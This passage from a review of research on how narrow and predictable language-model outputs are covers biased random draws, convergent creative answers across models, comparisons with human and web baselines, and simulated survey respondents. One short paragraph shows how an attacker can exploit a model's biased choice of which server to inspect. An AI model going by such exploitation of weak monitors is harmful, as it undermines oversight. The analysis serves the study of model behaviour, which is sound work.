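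With 1,000 draws, a coin meant to give 70% 1s fails the test if it is off by only about four points, so the size of the error is more informative than whether a model passes. For that coin, the errors in the batches ranged from almost zero to 16 points. In separate requests, seven of the 11 models were off by about 30 points, the same error a model would make by always answering 1.

Separate requests use the same lopsided probabilities each time, so collecting more answers does not reduce the bias. If the model instead generates a batch of values in one response, another 7 can become less likely after several 7s, which evens out the totals. But balanced totals don't prove randomness, since the digits 0 to 9 repeated in order a hundred times are perfectly balanced and completely predictable.

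Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in batches from Gemini 2.5 Pro, where digits tended to repeat every ten places. Across many batches, the first value did not follow the requested distribution either. When they instead requested one digit at a time and listed all the earlier ones in the prompt, the overall digit counts were reasonably uniform, but the model tended to move away from recent digits. When the prompt gave only the latest digit, the model jumped back and forth between low digits and 7.

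West and Potts studied this avoidance of repeats in lists of ten numbers from 0 to 10. A truly random list typically has about three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. Three was also the most common number of repeats in the base models' lists, but zero was the most common for every post-trained version. Hu and colleagues compare this avoidance with the gambler's fallacy, such as the belief in roulette that black is due after a run of red. Post-training is a likelier source of the habit than human writing, because the base models also learned from human writing and showed the habit much less strongly. Perhaps a list with repeats looks like a poor answer to a human rater, but none of these studies tests that explanation.

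### Newer models

Newer and larger models are not reliably better at these tests. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 sampling problems, including descriptions of everyday random events and short programs whose output depends on chance. It collected 100 separate answers to each problem and used a more lenient test than Zhao and colleagues did. The best model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Super, passed 33% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, while the older GPT-4o passed 24% and a Qwen model with only two billion parameters passed 18%.

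Sonnet passed 98% of the problems when the test used only two answers per problem, so a quick check would have missed the failure. Those scores came from models with reasoning turned off. Turning it on raised the pass rates of four models by at most 3.5 points on the text and programming problems.

Some models do well on these tests in one language and fail in another. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 was nearly uniform when it chose whole numbers from −10 to 10 in English, but always gave the same answer in Chinese. Several models showed a similar contrast on coin flips. A good result in one language is therefore weak evidence of a good result in another.

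### Do dice predict stories or survey answers?

Poor sampling carries over to tasks that require the same kind of draw. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical exam questions each, with the correct answer equally likely to be A, B, C or D. GPT-4o made B the correct answer in 47% of its questions and D in 6%. The researchers also asked for descriptions of people in coats, with heights and coat colours drawn from stated distributions. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, and every model's heights varied far less than the prompt specified.

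The same problem can make a model exploitable. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, chosen with equal probability. An attacker who always picks the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time against a truly random guard, but at least 96.6% of the time against these models.

Surveys are a harder case because no prompt states the correct distribution. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and had it answer 100 questions from real US opinion surveys. In a smaller test with 50 repeats, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of person and question. A real person might also answer consistently, so this alone is not a fault. The distance from the actual survey results is better evidence. The total variation distance was 0.46 for the pooled answers and 0.22 when GPT-4o estimated the whole distribution in one reply.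 GPT-4o therefore failed at both dice and surveys, but this does not show that a model's dice score predicts the size of its survey error.

Abaskohi and colleagues compared seven models' scores on their benchmark with scores on two benchmarks for creative tasks, NoveltyBench and CREATE. The correlation was 0.65 with NoveltyBench's measure of useful variety and 0.75 to 0.78 with the CREATE scores. These measures also reward quality, so the correlations may partly reflect general ability. The correlation with the number of distinct answers was −0.21, but it rises to about +0.58 without one small Llama model, which gave many different answers of little use. Seven models are too few to settle whether scores on the benchmark track diversity in creative tasks.

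West and Potts found another hint in a small contest with human judges, where the base models, which were also better at random numbers, wrote the most original poems. Zhang, Schwarzschild and their co-authors fine-tuned Llama 2 to spread its answers over valid options on simple tasks. It then wrote biographies with four times as many different first names and 1.5 times as many careers. But the training tasks included first names and occupations, so some of the gain may come from direct practice.

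Results for dice and stories may also differ because a random number depends on one choice, while a story depends on many. If a story involved ten independent choices and the model took its default on each with a probability of 78%, only about 8% of its stories would use all ten defaults. The stories would look varied even though each feature was narrow. A model could also simulate dice rolls with the correct distribution and still give every story the same plot. Failure at dice is a good reason to test the actual task, but a researcher cannot use it to predict how narrow the stories will be.

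### What a random-number tool repairs

When the options and their probabilities are known, software can make the random choice. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code, and found that this worked only with a proper seed, the starting value from which a program calculates its random numbers. The models' code usually set no seed, and the system that ran it appeared to start from the same one each time, so separate requests kept producing the same number. Telling the model to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction, and requests made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results.

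A more dependable approach is to generate a random number outside the model and put it in the prompt. For example, given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, a model can multiply 0.639 by seven to get 4.47 and pick the fifth colour. With this method, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters passed tests on uniform and bell-shaped distributions.

Asking a model to invent its own source of randomness is less reliable. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked each model for 1,000 random strings drawn from 95 characters. Claude Opus 4.6 used only 68 of them and Kimi-K2.5 only 29. Their solution is to have the model write two strings and compare them position by position, recording a 1 wherever the first string's character comes later in the character set. If the strings are independent and have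 the same biases, each is equally likely to have the later character, apart from ties. This method had the lowest error in 24 of 25 tests, although two strings written in the same reply may not be independent.

A random draw settles only the choice that the researcher assigns to it. Software can pick a character's name from birth records or place an exam answer at B, but it can pick a plot only if someone has already listed the options. If the model writes that list, the draw will be fair among the listed plots but cannot produce one that the model left out. The model also writes the rest of the story, so a thousand stories with randomly chosen names can still share the same plot.

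## Repeated sampling of open-ended prompts across many models

A request for a poem or a slogan has no correct distribution of answers, as a coin flip does, so researchers collect many answers and measure how similar they are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 70 language models in *Artificial Hivemind*. According to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, the study began after a professor noticed that students scattered around the country had submitted similar essays. The professor doubted that they had collaborated and told a former student, Liwei Jiang, who set out to test whether AI could explain the similarity.

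The term "artificial hivemind" covers narrowness both within each model and across models. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published a reanalysis of many of the same answers. They reproduced a central measurement but disputed its interpretation.

### The Infinity-Chat study

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept those that allow many good answers. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 prompts in 17 categories. Examples include a request for a blurb introducing an invented religion and a question about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. For the main tests, the researchers chose 100 prompts and collected 50 answers to each from every model. The main text covers 25 of the models, for a total of 125,000 answers.

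They embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and calculated the mean pairwise similarity of the 50 answers each model gave to each prompt. The mean exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to the same prompt from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Randomly chosen answers to different prompts had similarities of about 0.1 to 0.2.

Some answers matched word for word, including a motto produced by two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The shared motto is weak evidence of convergence across the industry, since models from one developer are likely to share training data and methods. Short answers also match easily. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people asked to complete "as busy as a" would often agree too.

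Jiang and colleagues also had people rate 15 answers to each of 50 prompts, with 25 ratings per answer, and compared the average ratings with scores from language models, reward models and model judges. The scores agreed less with the human ratings when the comparison covered only answers that people considered about equally good. The researchers argue that a reward model that scores such answers differently could teach a language model to favour one of them. This is plausible, but the study did not train a model to test it. Some of the drop in agreement is also a statistical effect, because correlations tend to fall when the range of ratings is narrower, even if the scoring is no less accurate.

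### Metaphors for time

The study's best-known figure shows answers to "Write a metaphor about time" from 25 models. Each answer is a point on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. Jiang and colleagues described the points as forming "just two primary clusters", a large one of answers that compare time to a river and a smaller one of answers that compare it to a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this description on two sets of replies. They collected 750 from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original researchers gave them another 2,150 from 43 models with downloadable weights, a different set from the 25 in the figure. The prompts also differed slightly. The original paper printed "about time", but its models had received "involving time". In a check on 13 models, the wording made only a modest difference.

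The two-dimensional map captured only 18% of the variation in the embeddings of the 2,150 shared replies, so it can hide much of their structure. Standard clustering methods found between 4 and 44 clusters in the full embeddings, though some coarser settings returned exactly two. Because the number of clusters depends so much on the settings, it is weak evidence of the number of metaphors.

A more direct test uses the metaphor labels that Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 assign from the text alone. The table gives the share of replies that used each of four metaphors. The columns for all replies can total more than 100% because a reply may contain several metaphors.

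| Metaphor | All 750 new replies | The 617 new replies with one metaphor | All 2,150 shared replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Thief | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

One metaphor dominates, and there is no second large cluster. The rest form a long tail, and many of them come from models that answered with a list. In the new replies, 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in lists, which five of the 15 models produced. In the shared replies, 66 of the 144 metaphors appeared only in the 50 replies from one Qwen model that tended to brainstorm.

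The correction therefore makes the replies in this example look more concentrated than the original description did. Among the 617 replies with one metaphor, two chosen at random have a 73% chance of using the same one, even though they usually come from different models. A researcher who asked all 15 models for a single metaphor would mostly get river metaphors.

However, time is not a typical topic. Claude Fable 5 also sorted 100 replies on each of twelve topics by their main idea. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the replies about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature. It was below 30% for six of the twelve topics. The figure for time therefore shows how narrow models can be, but overstates how narrow they usually are.

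It is also unclear how often people would choose a river. The comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and a model that uses it often may just reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues note that without human answers to the same prompt, the replies fit both explanations.

### Why a similarity threshold needs a null

Suppose that one model writes "Time is a river that carries each moment out of reach" and another writes "Time is a thief that steals our hours one by one," and that the embeddings of these sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.82. To judge whether the models have converged, we need to compare this number with a null, which is the similarity we would expect if the suspected narrowing were absent.

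Any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be far more similar than answers to unrelated prompts, whether people or models wrote them. The river and thief answers share a language, a subject, a form and roughly a length because the prompt was the same, whereas an answer about time and an answer about oxygen have almost nothing in common. Using answers to unrelated prompts as the null therefore makes a similarity of 0.82 look extraordinary. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.11 for such pairs, and only about one in 2,000 exceeded 0.8.

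A stricter null uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues identified these pairs in two ways, using answers shared by Jiang's team. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per prompt and assigned each answer to one idea. For 50 prompts, a clustering program grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the researchers compared answers from different groups. The clustering method is partly circular because it uses the same embeddings to form the groups and to measure similarity, but the two methods gave similar medians.

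| Pairs of answers | Prompts | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 50 | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to Claude | 15 | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 50 | 0.72 | 32% |

The similarity between the river and the thief is not unusual by this standard, since between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas score above 0.8. The expected similarity also depends heavily on the prompt. In the clustering analysis, the typical similarity between different groups ranged from 0.26 for one prompt to 0.90 for another. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, researchers would miss a lot of repetition on the first prompt and find convergence on the second even when the ideas differed.

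Some excess similarity remains, but its size is uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues report that same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 similarity about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. They calculated this ratio by dividing 61.2%, from the original study, by their own 32% and 20% for pairs with different ideas. The original study describes the 61.2% as a share of response pairs, but it appears to be a share of averages, one for each model and prompt. The two kinds of share are not comparable, because a model can average 0.82 on a prompt while many of its individual pairs fall below 0.8. The abstract of the reanalysis gives a better-matched comparison, in which 28% to 44% of all same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8, only about 1.4 times the share for pairs with different ideas.

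Even a clear excess over this null would not prove that the models are too narrow. The null is too low in one respect, because it contains no repeated ideas, and a varied group of people would sometimes repeat one another and so exceed it too. It may also be too high, because models wrote all the answers in it. If models share a way of writing about time, that style makes an answer about a river more similar to one about a thief, and the null includes this extra similarity in the baseline.

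Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether each model has its own style by comparing answers to different prompts. The median similarity was 0.111 when both answers came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models, so a model's own style added almost nothing to the similarity. This does not rule out a style that all the models share, or one that appears only within a topic. Human answers to the same prompts would be the best baseline, since they would show how much similarity to expect from ordinary repetition and a shared subject.

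### A human reference for other prompts

Neither study has such a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts through crowdsourcing, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers and did not use them.

Davey, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared model answers with human answers from an existing collection, OpenAssistant2. They used 390 of its prompts in 13 languages, each with about three answers by different people, and sampled 50 answers to each prompt from 23 models with downloadable weights. Measured with the original study's embedding model, the average similarity was 0.657 between answers by two people, 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.857 between two answers from the same model.

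Because each person answered a prompt only once, the fairest comparison is between different people and different models. Dividing 0.750 by 0.657 gives a collision ratio of 1.14. The ratio for repeated answers from one model is 1.30, but its human figure includes differences between people, which one person's repeated answers would not. Both ratios suggest narrowing. As the example with the twenty metaphors showed, an embedding-based ratio can be close to 1 even when a few ideas dominate, so 1.14 does not necessarily mean the narrowing is slight.

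The similarity of human answers also supports the criticism of the original null. Different people's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657, far above the 0.11 for unrelated prompts and not much below the 0.70 to 0.72 for models' different ideas. The prompts came from different collections, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Length is a more serious problem because the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and longer answers may resemble each other more because they cover the same points. Davey and colleagues checked this for repeated answers from one model by cutting texts to 500 characters, and the gap between models and people remained. They did not apply this check when comparing different models. The cut shortened 80% of the models' answers but only 38% of the human ones, so they were often comparing the opening of a model's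 answer with a complete human answer.

Repeated answers from one model were more alike than people's answers in all 13 languages, and this gap appeared with three embedding models and with a measure based only on wording. The comparison between different models used only one embedding model, and its result was reversed in Basque, where people's answers were more alike than the models'. Basque was also among the languages that the models translated into worst. Across the study, models that translated better into a language tended to show a larger gap in it. This is only an association, but it suggests that improving a model's command of a language will not by itself make its answers more varied.

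### How much do different models overlap?

Jiang and colleagues examined whether clusters of near-identical answers come from one model or many, which an average similarity does not show. They pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each prompt, picked out the 50 most similar to each other, and counted how many models had produced them. The 50 answers came from about 8 models on average, and from more than 10 for some prompts. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from a single model.

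Schaeffer and colleagues call this the original study's best-designed measurement but point out that it lacks the opposite benchmark. Suppose that the answers revealed nothing about which model wrote them, so that picking 50 was like drawing them at random. The chance that a particular model contributes none of the 50 is

$$\binom{1200}{50}\Big/\binom{1250}{50} \approx 0.125,$$

and the expected number of models is 25 × 0.875, or about 21.9. The observed 8 is well above 1 but further from 21.9. Even this is only a rough guide, because the 50 most similar answers are not a random draw. Nobody has calculated how many models to expect if 25 varied writers answered the same prompt.

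Among the newer replies, two from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805 across the twelve metaphor topics, close to what the original study found with older models. The published variances imply a similarity of about 0.65 between replies from different models. About 44% of the total variation in the embeddings was therefore between models, and a researcher who sampled only one model would miss it.

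That variation need not consist of different ideas. For metaphors about time, differences between models made up an even larger share of the variation, 52%, although most replies from the whole group compared time to a river. Much of the difference must therefore be in something other than the main metaphor, such as wording, length, or whether a model gave a list. Using several models may make a dataset's prose more varied without adding many ideas, so researchers need to count the ideas separately.

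### Five rewordings and the argument about training

The first version of the original study concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level" because most of the similarity persisted in a test of min-p sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method does not show that others would fail, and that the study did not test a change in training. They also cite an earlier reanalysis that found no evidence in human ratings that min-p increases diversity.

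To see whether a cheaper change could help, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request "Write a metaphor about" a topic in five ways:

- They asked for a "creative" metaphor.
- They asked for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés.
- They asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain, with bonus points for creativity and originality.
- They told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.
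- They told it to consider what most language models would write and deliberately choose something else.

They collected 50 replies from each of 15 models for each wording of each of the twelve topics. All five rewordings increased the average spread of the embeddings, both within models and in the combined pool. The poet instruction had the largest effect, raising the pool's average dissimilarity (Rao's quadratic entropy) from 0.34 to 0.44 and the average effective rank within a model from 17 to 29. The poet replies were about a quarter shorter than replies to the original wording, so longer replies do not explain the increase.

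The rewordings led each model to vary its own replies more, but the models as a group still centred on much the same embedding region. The researchers compared the average direction of each model's embeddings and found that four of the five rewordings brought the models slightly closer together.

It is less clear whether the rewordings produced more ideas. Claude Fable 5 sorted replies by idea for the original request, the poet instruction and the instruction to avoid what most models would write. Among the replies it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with both rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant.

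This count could easily have missed new ideas. An idea counted only if it appeared in at least 10 of the 100 replies labelled for a topic, and the share of replies that matched none of the counted ideas rose from 20% to around 40%. Those replies might contain many rare new metaphors or just confused writing. The researchers did not assess quality, so the result shows that prompting can reduce reliance on a default, but not that it produces more good ideas.

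Jiang and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 27 October 2025 and a revised version on 6 October 2026, a week after the reanalysis appeared. In the first version, they introduced the comparison between unrelated prompts as "a baseline". In the revision, they call it only a reference for scale and soften the conclusion about training. The changes address two of the main objections, although the timing alone does not prove that they were a reply.

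## Comparisons with human answers and with web search

A researcher who finds that a model keeps comparing time to a river needs to know how often people would do the same. Several teams have collected such a baseline for open-ended prompts, some by having people answer the prompts and others by using published papers or web pages.

For *NoveltyBench* (2025), Zhang, Diddee and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that allow many good answers, such as "Name one person who won the Fields Medal" and "What's the best car to get in 2023?" Eight of the researchers answered each prompt once for comparison. For these two prompts, they named seven different mathematicians and eight different cars. In five sample answers to each, GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani four times and the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times. Some of the human variety was error, since one person recommended a 2025 car.

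The benchmark treats two answers as the same unless a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix. To count distinct answers, a program compares each new answer with one random member of every existing group and starts a new group if none match. A single wrong comparison can split a group or merge two, so small differences between models mean little.

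The full benchmark adds 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT users. In ten answers to the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8 distinct ones, GPT-4o averaged 2.9, and a Llama model with only a billion parameters averaged 6.7. The Llama model scored below GPT-4o, however, on a measure that also accounts for quality. On the 100 prompts with human answers, three leading models gave fewer distinct answers in eight attempts than eight people did. The human score appears only as a line on a chart, so the exact gap is unclear. When the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, they roughly matched the people.

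Zhang and colleagues expect eight people from one institution to vary less than the general public. That is likely, but the eight were also building a test of variety, which may have led them to avoid obvious answers.

### Eight people, or one person asked eight times

The human reference in *NoveltyBench* and the human figure in the multilingual comparison by Davey and colleagues both include differences between people, which would be absent from one person's repeated answers. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) uses questions that each person answers twice to separate variation within a person from variation between people.

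Their human data came from an earlier experiment in which people twice chose, from 88 colours, the one they most associated with a word. The distance between one person's two choices measures variation within that person, and the average distance between different people's choices measures variation between people. If everyone drew from the same distribution, the two distances would be equal on average. A person's two choices were usually closer together than the choices of different people, so people differed in their underlying associations.

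This distinction shows why raising the temperature cannot by itself create a varied population. If all the simulated people receive the same prompt, they share one output distribution. A higher temperature widens that distribution, but one simulated person's answers will then differ from each other as much as they differ from anyone else's. Describing a different person in each prompt could give each simulated person their own distribution.

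The experiment supports this argument only in part. Murthy and her co-authors had ten open models play 150 people and give two colours for each of 199 words. They scored each population by the average absolute difference between the two distances, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Real people scored 15.8 and every model scored lower. A higher temperature raised the models' scores slightly, but less than changes to the prompt did.

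However, this score can rise without real differences between people. If everyone picks black or white by tossing a coin, each person's two choices are either identical or far apart, while the average distance between people lies in between. Every person then adds to the score even though they all behave alike. This may be why putting unrelated or scrambled Wikipedia sentences before the question raised diversity more than descriptions of people did.

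A second task does better at separating noise from real disagreement. Respondents judge which of two things is more like a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model then estimates the probability that a population contains more than one version of a concept. For people, this was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most language models scored well below that, although a few without preference training reached the human level. Two simulated people disagreed at least as often as two real people, but their disagreements rarely formed groups with consistently different views. All ten language models had about seven billion parameters and are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

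### Factual claims compared with web pages

For factual questions, web search results are a natural point of comparison. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared answers from 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 with Google's top 40 results on each of 155 topics, ranging from democracy to K-pop. Each model answered 200 differently worded prompts per topic.

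A language model split the answers and web pages into individual claims, about 70 million in all. A second program grouped two claims together if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would be in the same group. "The Berlin Wall fell in the 1980s" would not, because it follows from the first claim but doesn't imply it.

The researchers then calculated the effective number of claims as $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy. To make the samples comparable, they used the claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how much of each source's full range of claims its sample covered, then reduced the more complete samples to the coverage of the least complete. The search results usually covered less of their range than the models' answers did, so the figure for search is probably too low.

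Web search was more varied than the best model, GPT-5. It averaged 3,110 effective claims per topic, 18.7% more than GPT-5's 2,621. The gap was much wider for a typical model, which had about 940 effective claims when it answered from memory and about 1,600 when it received passages from web pages.

Variety increased in newer versions of the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI models, but not in newer versions of Qwen. This is good evidence against the idea that models have steadily become narrower in every respect. Variety decreased with model size. Small models had about 220 more effective claims than medium-sized models, which had about 190 more than large ones.

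Wright and colleagues suggest that large models repeat themselves more because they memorise more. Small models may also look more diverse because they make more mistakes, since the method counts false claims as well as true ones. It also counts false claims on web pages, so errors could explain part of the advantage of search too. The comparison with search also sets one model against many authors, much as *NoveltyBench* compares one model with eight people.

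The effective number does not show whose knowledge the claims reflect. For five of eight countries, the models' claims about local people and events matched English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language. No country showed a significant difference in the other direction.

This comparison included no 2026 models. More recently, *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) tested leading models in two domains and found that they often reduced a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

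### Better ideas, less varied sets

Models often produce ideas that people rate highly, which seems hard to reconcile with narrow output. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) measured both the quality and the diversity of the same ideas. It used 200 human ideas, randomly selected from a 2021 course in which 50 MBA students proposed products costing at most $50 for college students. GPT-4 supplied another 200 ideas, half of them after seeing six successful examples.

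About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea by how likely they would be to buy the product, from 0% to 100%. The students' ideas averaged 40%, and GPT-4's averaged 46% without examples and 49% with them. GPT-4 also produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. When a model rewrote the students' ideas in GPT-4's style, their ratings hardly changed, so better sales language does not explain the advantage.

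As a set, though, GPT-4's ideas were much more alike. Their average embedding similarity was 0.41 without examples and 0.43 with them, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas, which gives a collision ratio of about 1.9. Because people vary their wording more, the researchers had a model rephrase all 400 ideas and measured similarity again, and 80% to 90% of the gap remained.

These results are compatible because average quality depends on how good each idea is, while variety depends on how much the ideas differ from one another. Suppose there are 100 possible products. Twenty are practical accessories that many students would buy. The other 80 serve unusual needs, and most of them appeal to few people. A model that draws only on the 20 accessories will produce better ideas on average, but with less variety, than people who draw on all 100. It will also miss any exceptional product among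 the other 80.

The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy it. GPT-4 had more ideas with high purchase ratings and low novelty, the students had more with the reverse, and both had equally many that were high on both measures. A company that needs one good product might therefore do well with GPT-4, but one that wants ten different products has more reason to worry, because the 35 top-rated ideas could include several versions of the same product.

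Models' research ideas show a different kind of narrowness. Early studies found that people judged these ideas highly novel but often less feasible than human proposals, according to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026). The researchers instead tested whether models keep proposing the same type of research. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to each one. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, asked them to propose a new idea, and used the published paper as the human answer.

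GPT-5.4-mini sorted every idea into one of seven kinds of motivation and one of seven kinds of method. Its labels closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers. Connecting separate lines of work was the motivation for 12% of the published papers, compared with 47% to 64% of each model's ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the papers and in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas. The reported entropies convert to about 6.1 effective kinds of motivation for people and 2.9 to 4.4 for the models.

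Each model gave one idea per set of earlier works, so this is narrowness across prompts, in which ideas on different topics often take the same approach.

The wording of the task may have encouraged this preference, because it directed models to find gaps across the papers they received, but Chen and colleagues still found it with other prompts. Reasoning before answering strengthened it in both models they tested, raising the share of connecting motivations from 50% to 71% in one and from 52% to 59% in the other. The human reference is also limited because published papers are ideas that researchers chose to pursue and reviewers accepted, whereas the models' ideas are first proposals. Some of the difference may reflect that selection rather than how people brainstorm.

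### When the gap shrinks or reverses

The size of the gap varies between tasks. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed data from three earlier studies. When GPT-3 suggested alternative uses for objects, its ideas had an average similarity of 0.19, close to the 0.17 for Dutch students. For business ideas that solve problems by reusing materials, the similarity was 0.25 for people and between 0.45 and 0.64 for ideas produced with GPT-4, depending on the procedure. The two comparisons also used different models, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

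Measured diversity also depends on how a researcher collects the answers. GPT-4o's product ideas had an average dissimilarity of 0.68 when it wrote them in lists of 100, but only 0.45 when each idea came from a separate conversation. The students' ideas scored 0.77 and a mixture of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.76, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, matched the human and model procedures more closely. They had 99 people propose ten fitness products each, one at a time, and ran 99 conversations with GPT-4o in the same way. A model then classified each idea by its fitness area, the psychological need it served and the form of the product, which allowed 810 combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 of these, and GPT-4o's covered 89.

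Nearly all of this gap arose because GPT-4o's first ideas were much alike across sessions, while people's varied. Within a session, people and GPT-4o added new categories at the same rate, about one per idea. When each conversation began with a description of a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, GPT-4o also covered 208 combinations. Descriptions of well-known fitness entrepreneurs raised the total only to 164.

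In a second experiment, GPT-4o wrote short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then expanded them. With this procedure and the ordinary personas, 83 conversations covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people working normally and 184 for people who followed a similar procedure. The model's advantage was smaller when it had to produce ideas one at a time. More variety than people produce is useful for brainstorming, but it would be over-dispersion in a simulation of what people would suggest. The experiment did not measure whether the additional ideas were good.

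Deng and colleagues argue that embeddings exaggerate the gap between people and models. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37, while a model's "smart" kettlebell and "smart" jump rope scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors and an app. The standardised difference between people and GPT-4o was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as with categories. That ratio also depends on how noisy each measure is, and the rephrasing test with the students' products suggests that wording explains only a small part of the gap in that study. Both studies found less variety from the model under its ordinary prompt, but they differ on the size of the gap.

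Results for newer models are mixed. Most of the later models that Terwiesch and his co-authors tested wrote more varied lists than the original GPT-4, but o3-mini's were less varied and kept returning to desk organisers. With the fitness products, the first ideas from ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 4.2 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model may therefore write a more varied long list but give a more predictable first answer.

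*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) likewise found, across five models, that the wording of the task and the prompting method changed how original the ideas were, but ideas from different models remained similar. The study had no human comparison group, so its results show that originality can change but not whether it reaches a human level.

### Human answers that came from a machine

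A human reference is useful only if people wrote it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era? (2026)* warns that online workers' undisclosed use of language models can undermine crowdsourced data. Schaeffer and his co-authors discarded their crowdsourced answers for this reason.

Copied answers will usually make people look less varied than they are. Suppose that a share $c$ of the supposedly human answers comes from the model under study. The collision probability of the mixed set is

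$$C_{\text{mixed}} = (1-c)^2 C_{\text{human}} + 2c(1-c)\,C_{\text{cross}} + c^2 C_{\text{model}},$$

where $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the chance that a genuine human answer matches one from the model. If the three probabilities are 0.05 for people, 0.40 for the model and 0.10 between them, the true collision ratio is 8. With 4% of the answers copied, the measured ratio is about 7.4. With 30% copied, it falls to 3.9, and half the apparent narrowing disappears. The effect can reverse if the model's answers rarely match human ones, because a few copied answers then add variety to the human set.

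Estimates of the actual share vary. Terwiesch and colleagues cite audits of Prolific, a service that recruits study participants, which put AI contamination at about 4% and possibly below 1%. They cite these figures when discussing AI agents that complete surveys on their own, so the estimates may not include people who copy a chatbot's reply. For the fitness products, Deng and colleagues excluded 22 of their 121 participants for spending more than a tenth of the session on other screens. Some of them may have switched screens for innocent reasons, and the check would miss anyone who used a chatbot on a phone.

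Answers collected before chatbots became common, such as the students' product ideas from 2021, avoid the problem. Researchers can also recruit people they know, as the *NoveltyBench* team did, but such a group is likely to be small and unrepresentative. Published work offers less protection than it once did. Models may have helped write some of the research papers in Chen's comparison, which date from 2023 to 2026, and some of the web pages that Wright's team collected in January 2026.

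## Simulated survey respondents compared with real ones

Some researchers use a model's survey answers in place of people's. They give the model a persona, which is a description of a person, such as a 47-year-old woman from a small Polish town who has 14 years of education and is coping on her income. The model answers a survey question as that person. Thousands of these answers, each from a different persona, stand in for a population and are called a silicon sample.

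Argyle and colleagues raised hopes for simulated survey respondents with *Out of One, Many* (2023), in which they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 backstories based on real participants in a US election survey. The simulated and real answers had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 overall, but only about 0.02 among political independents in the 2020 data, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026).

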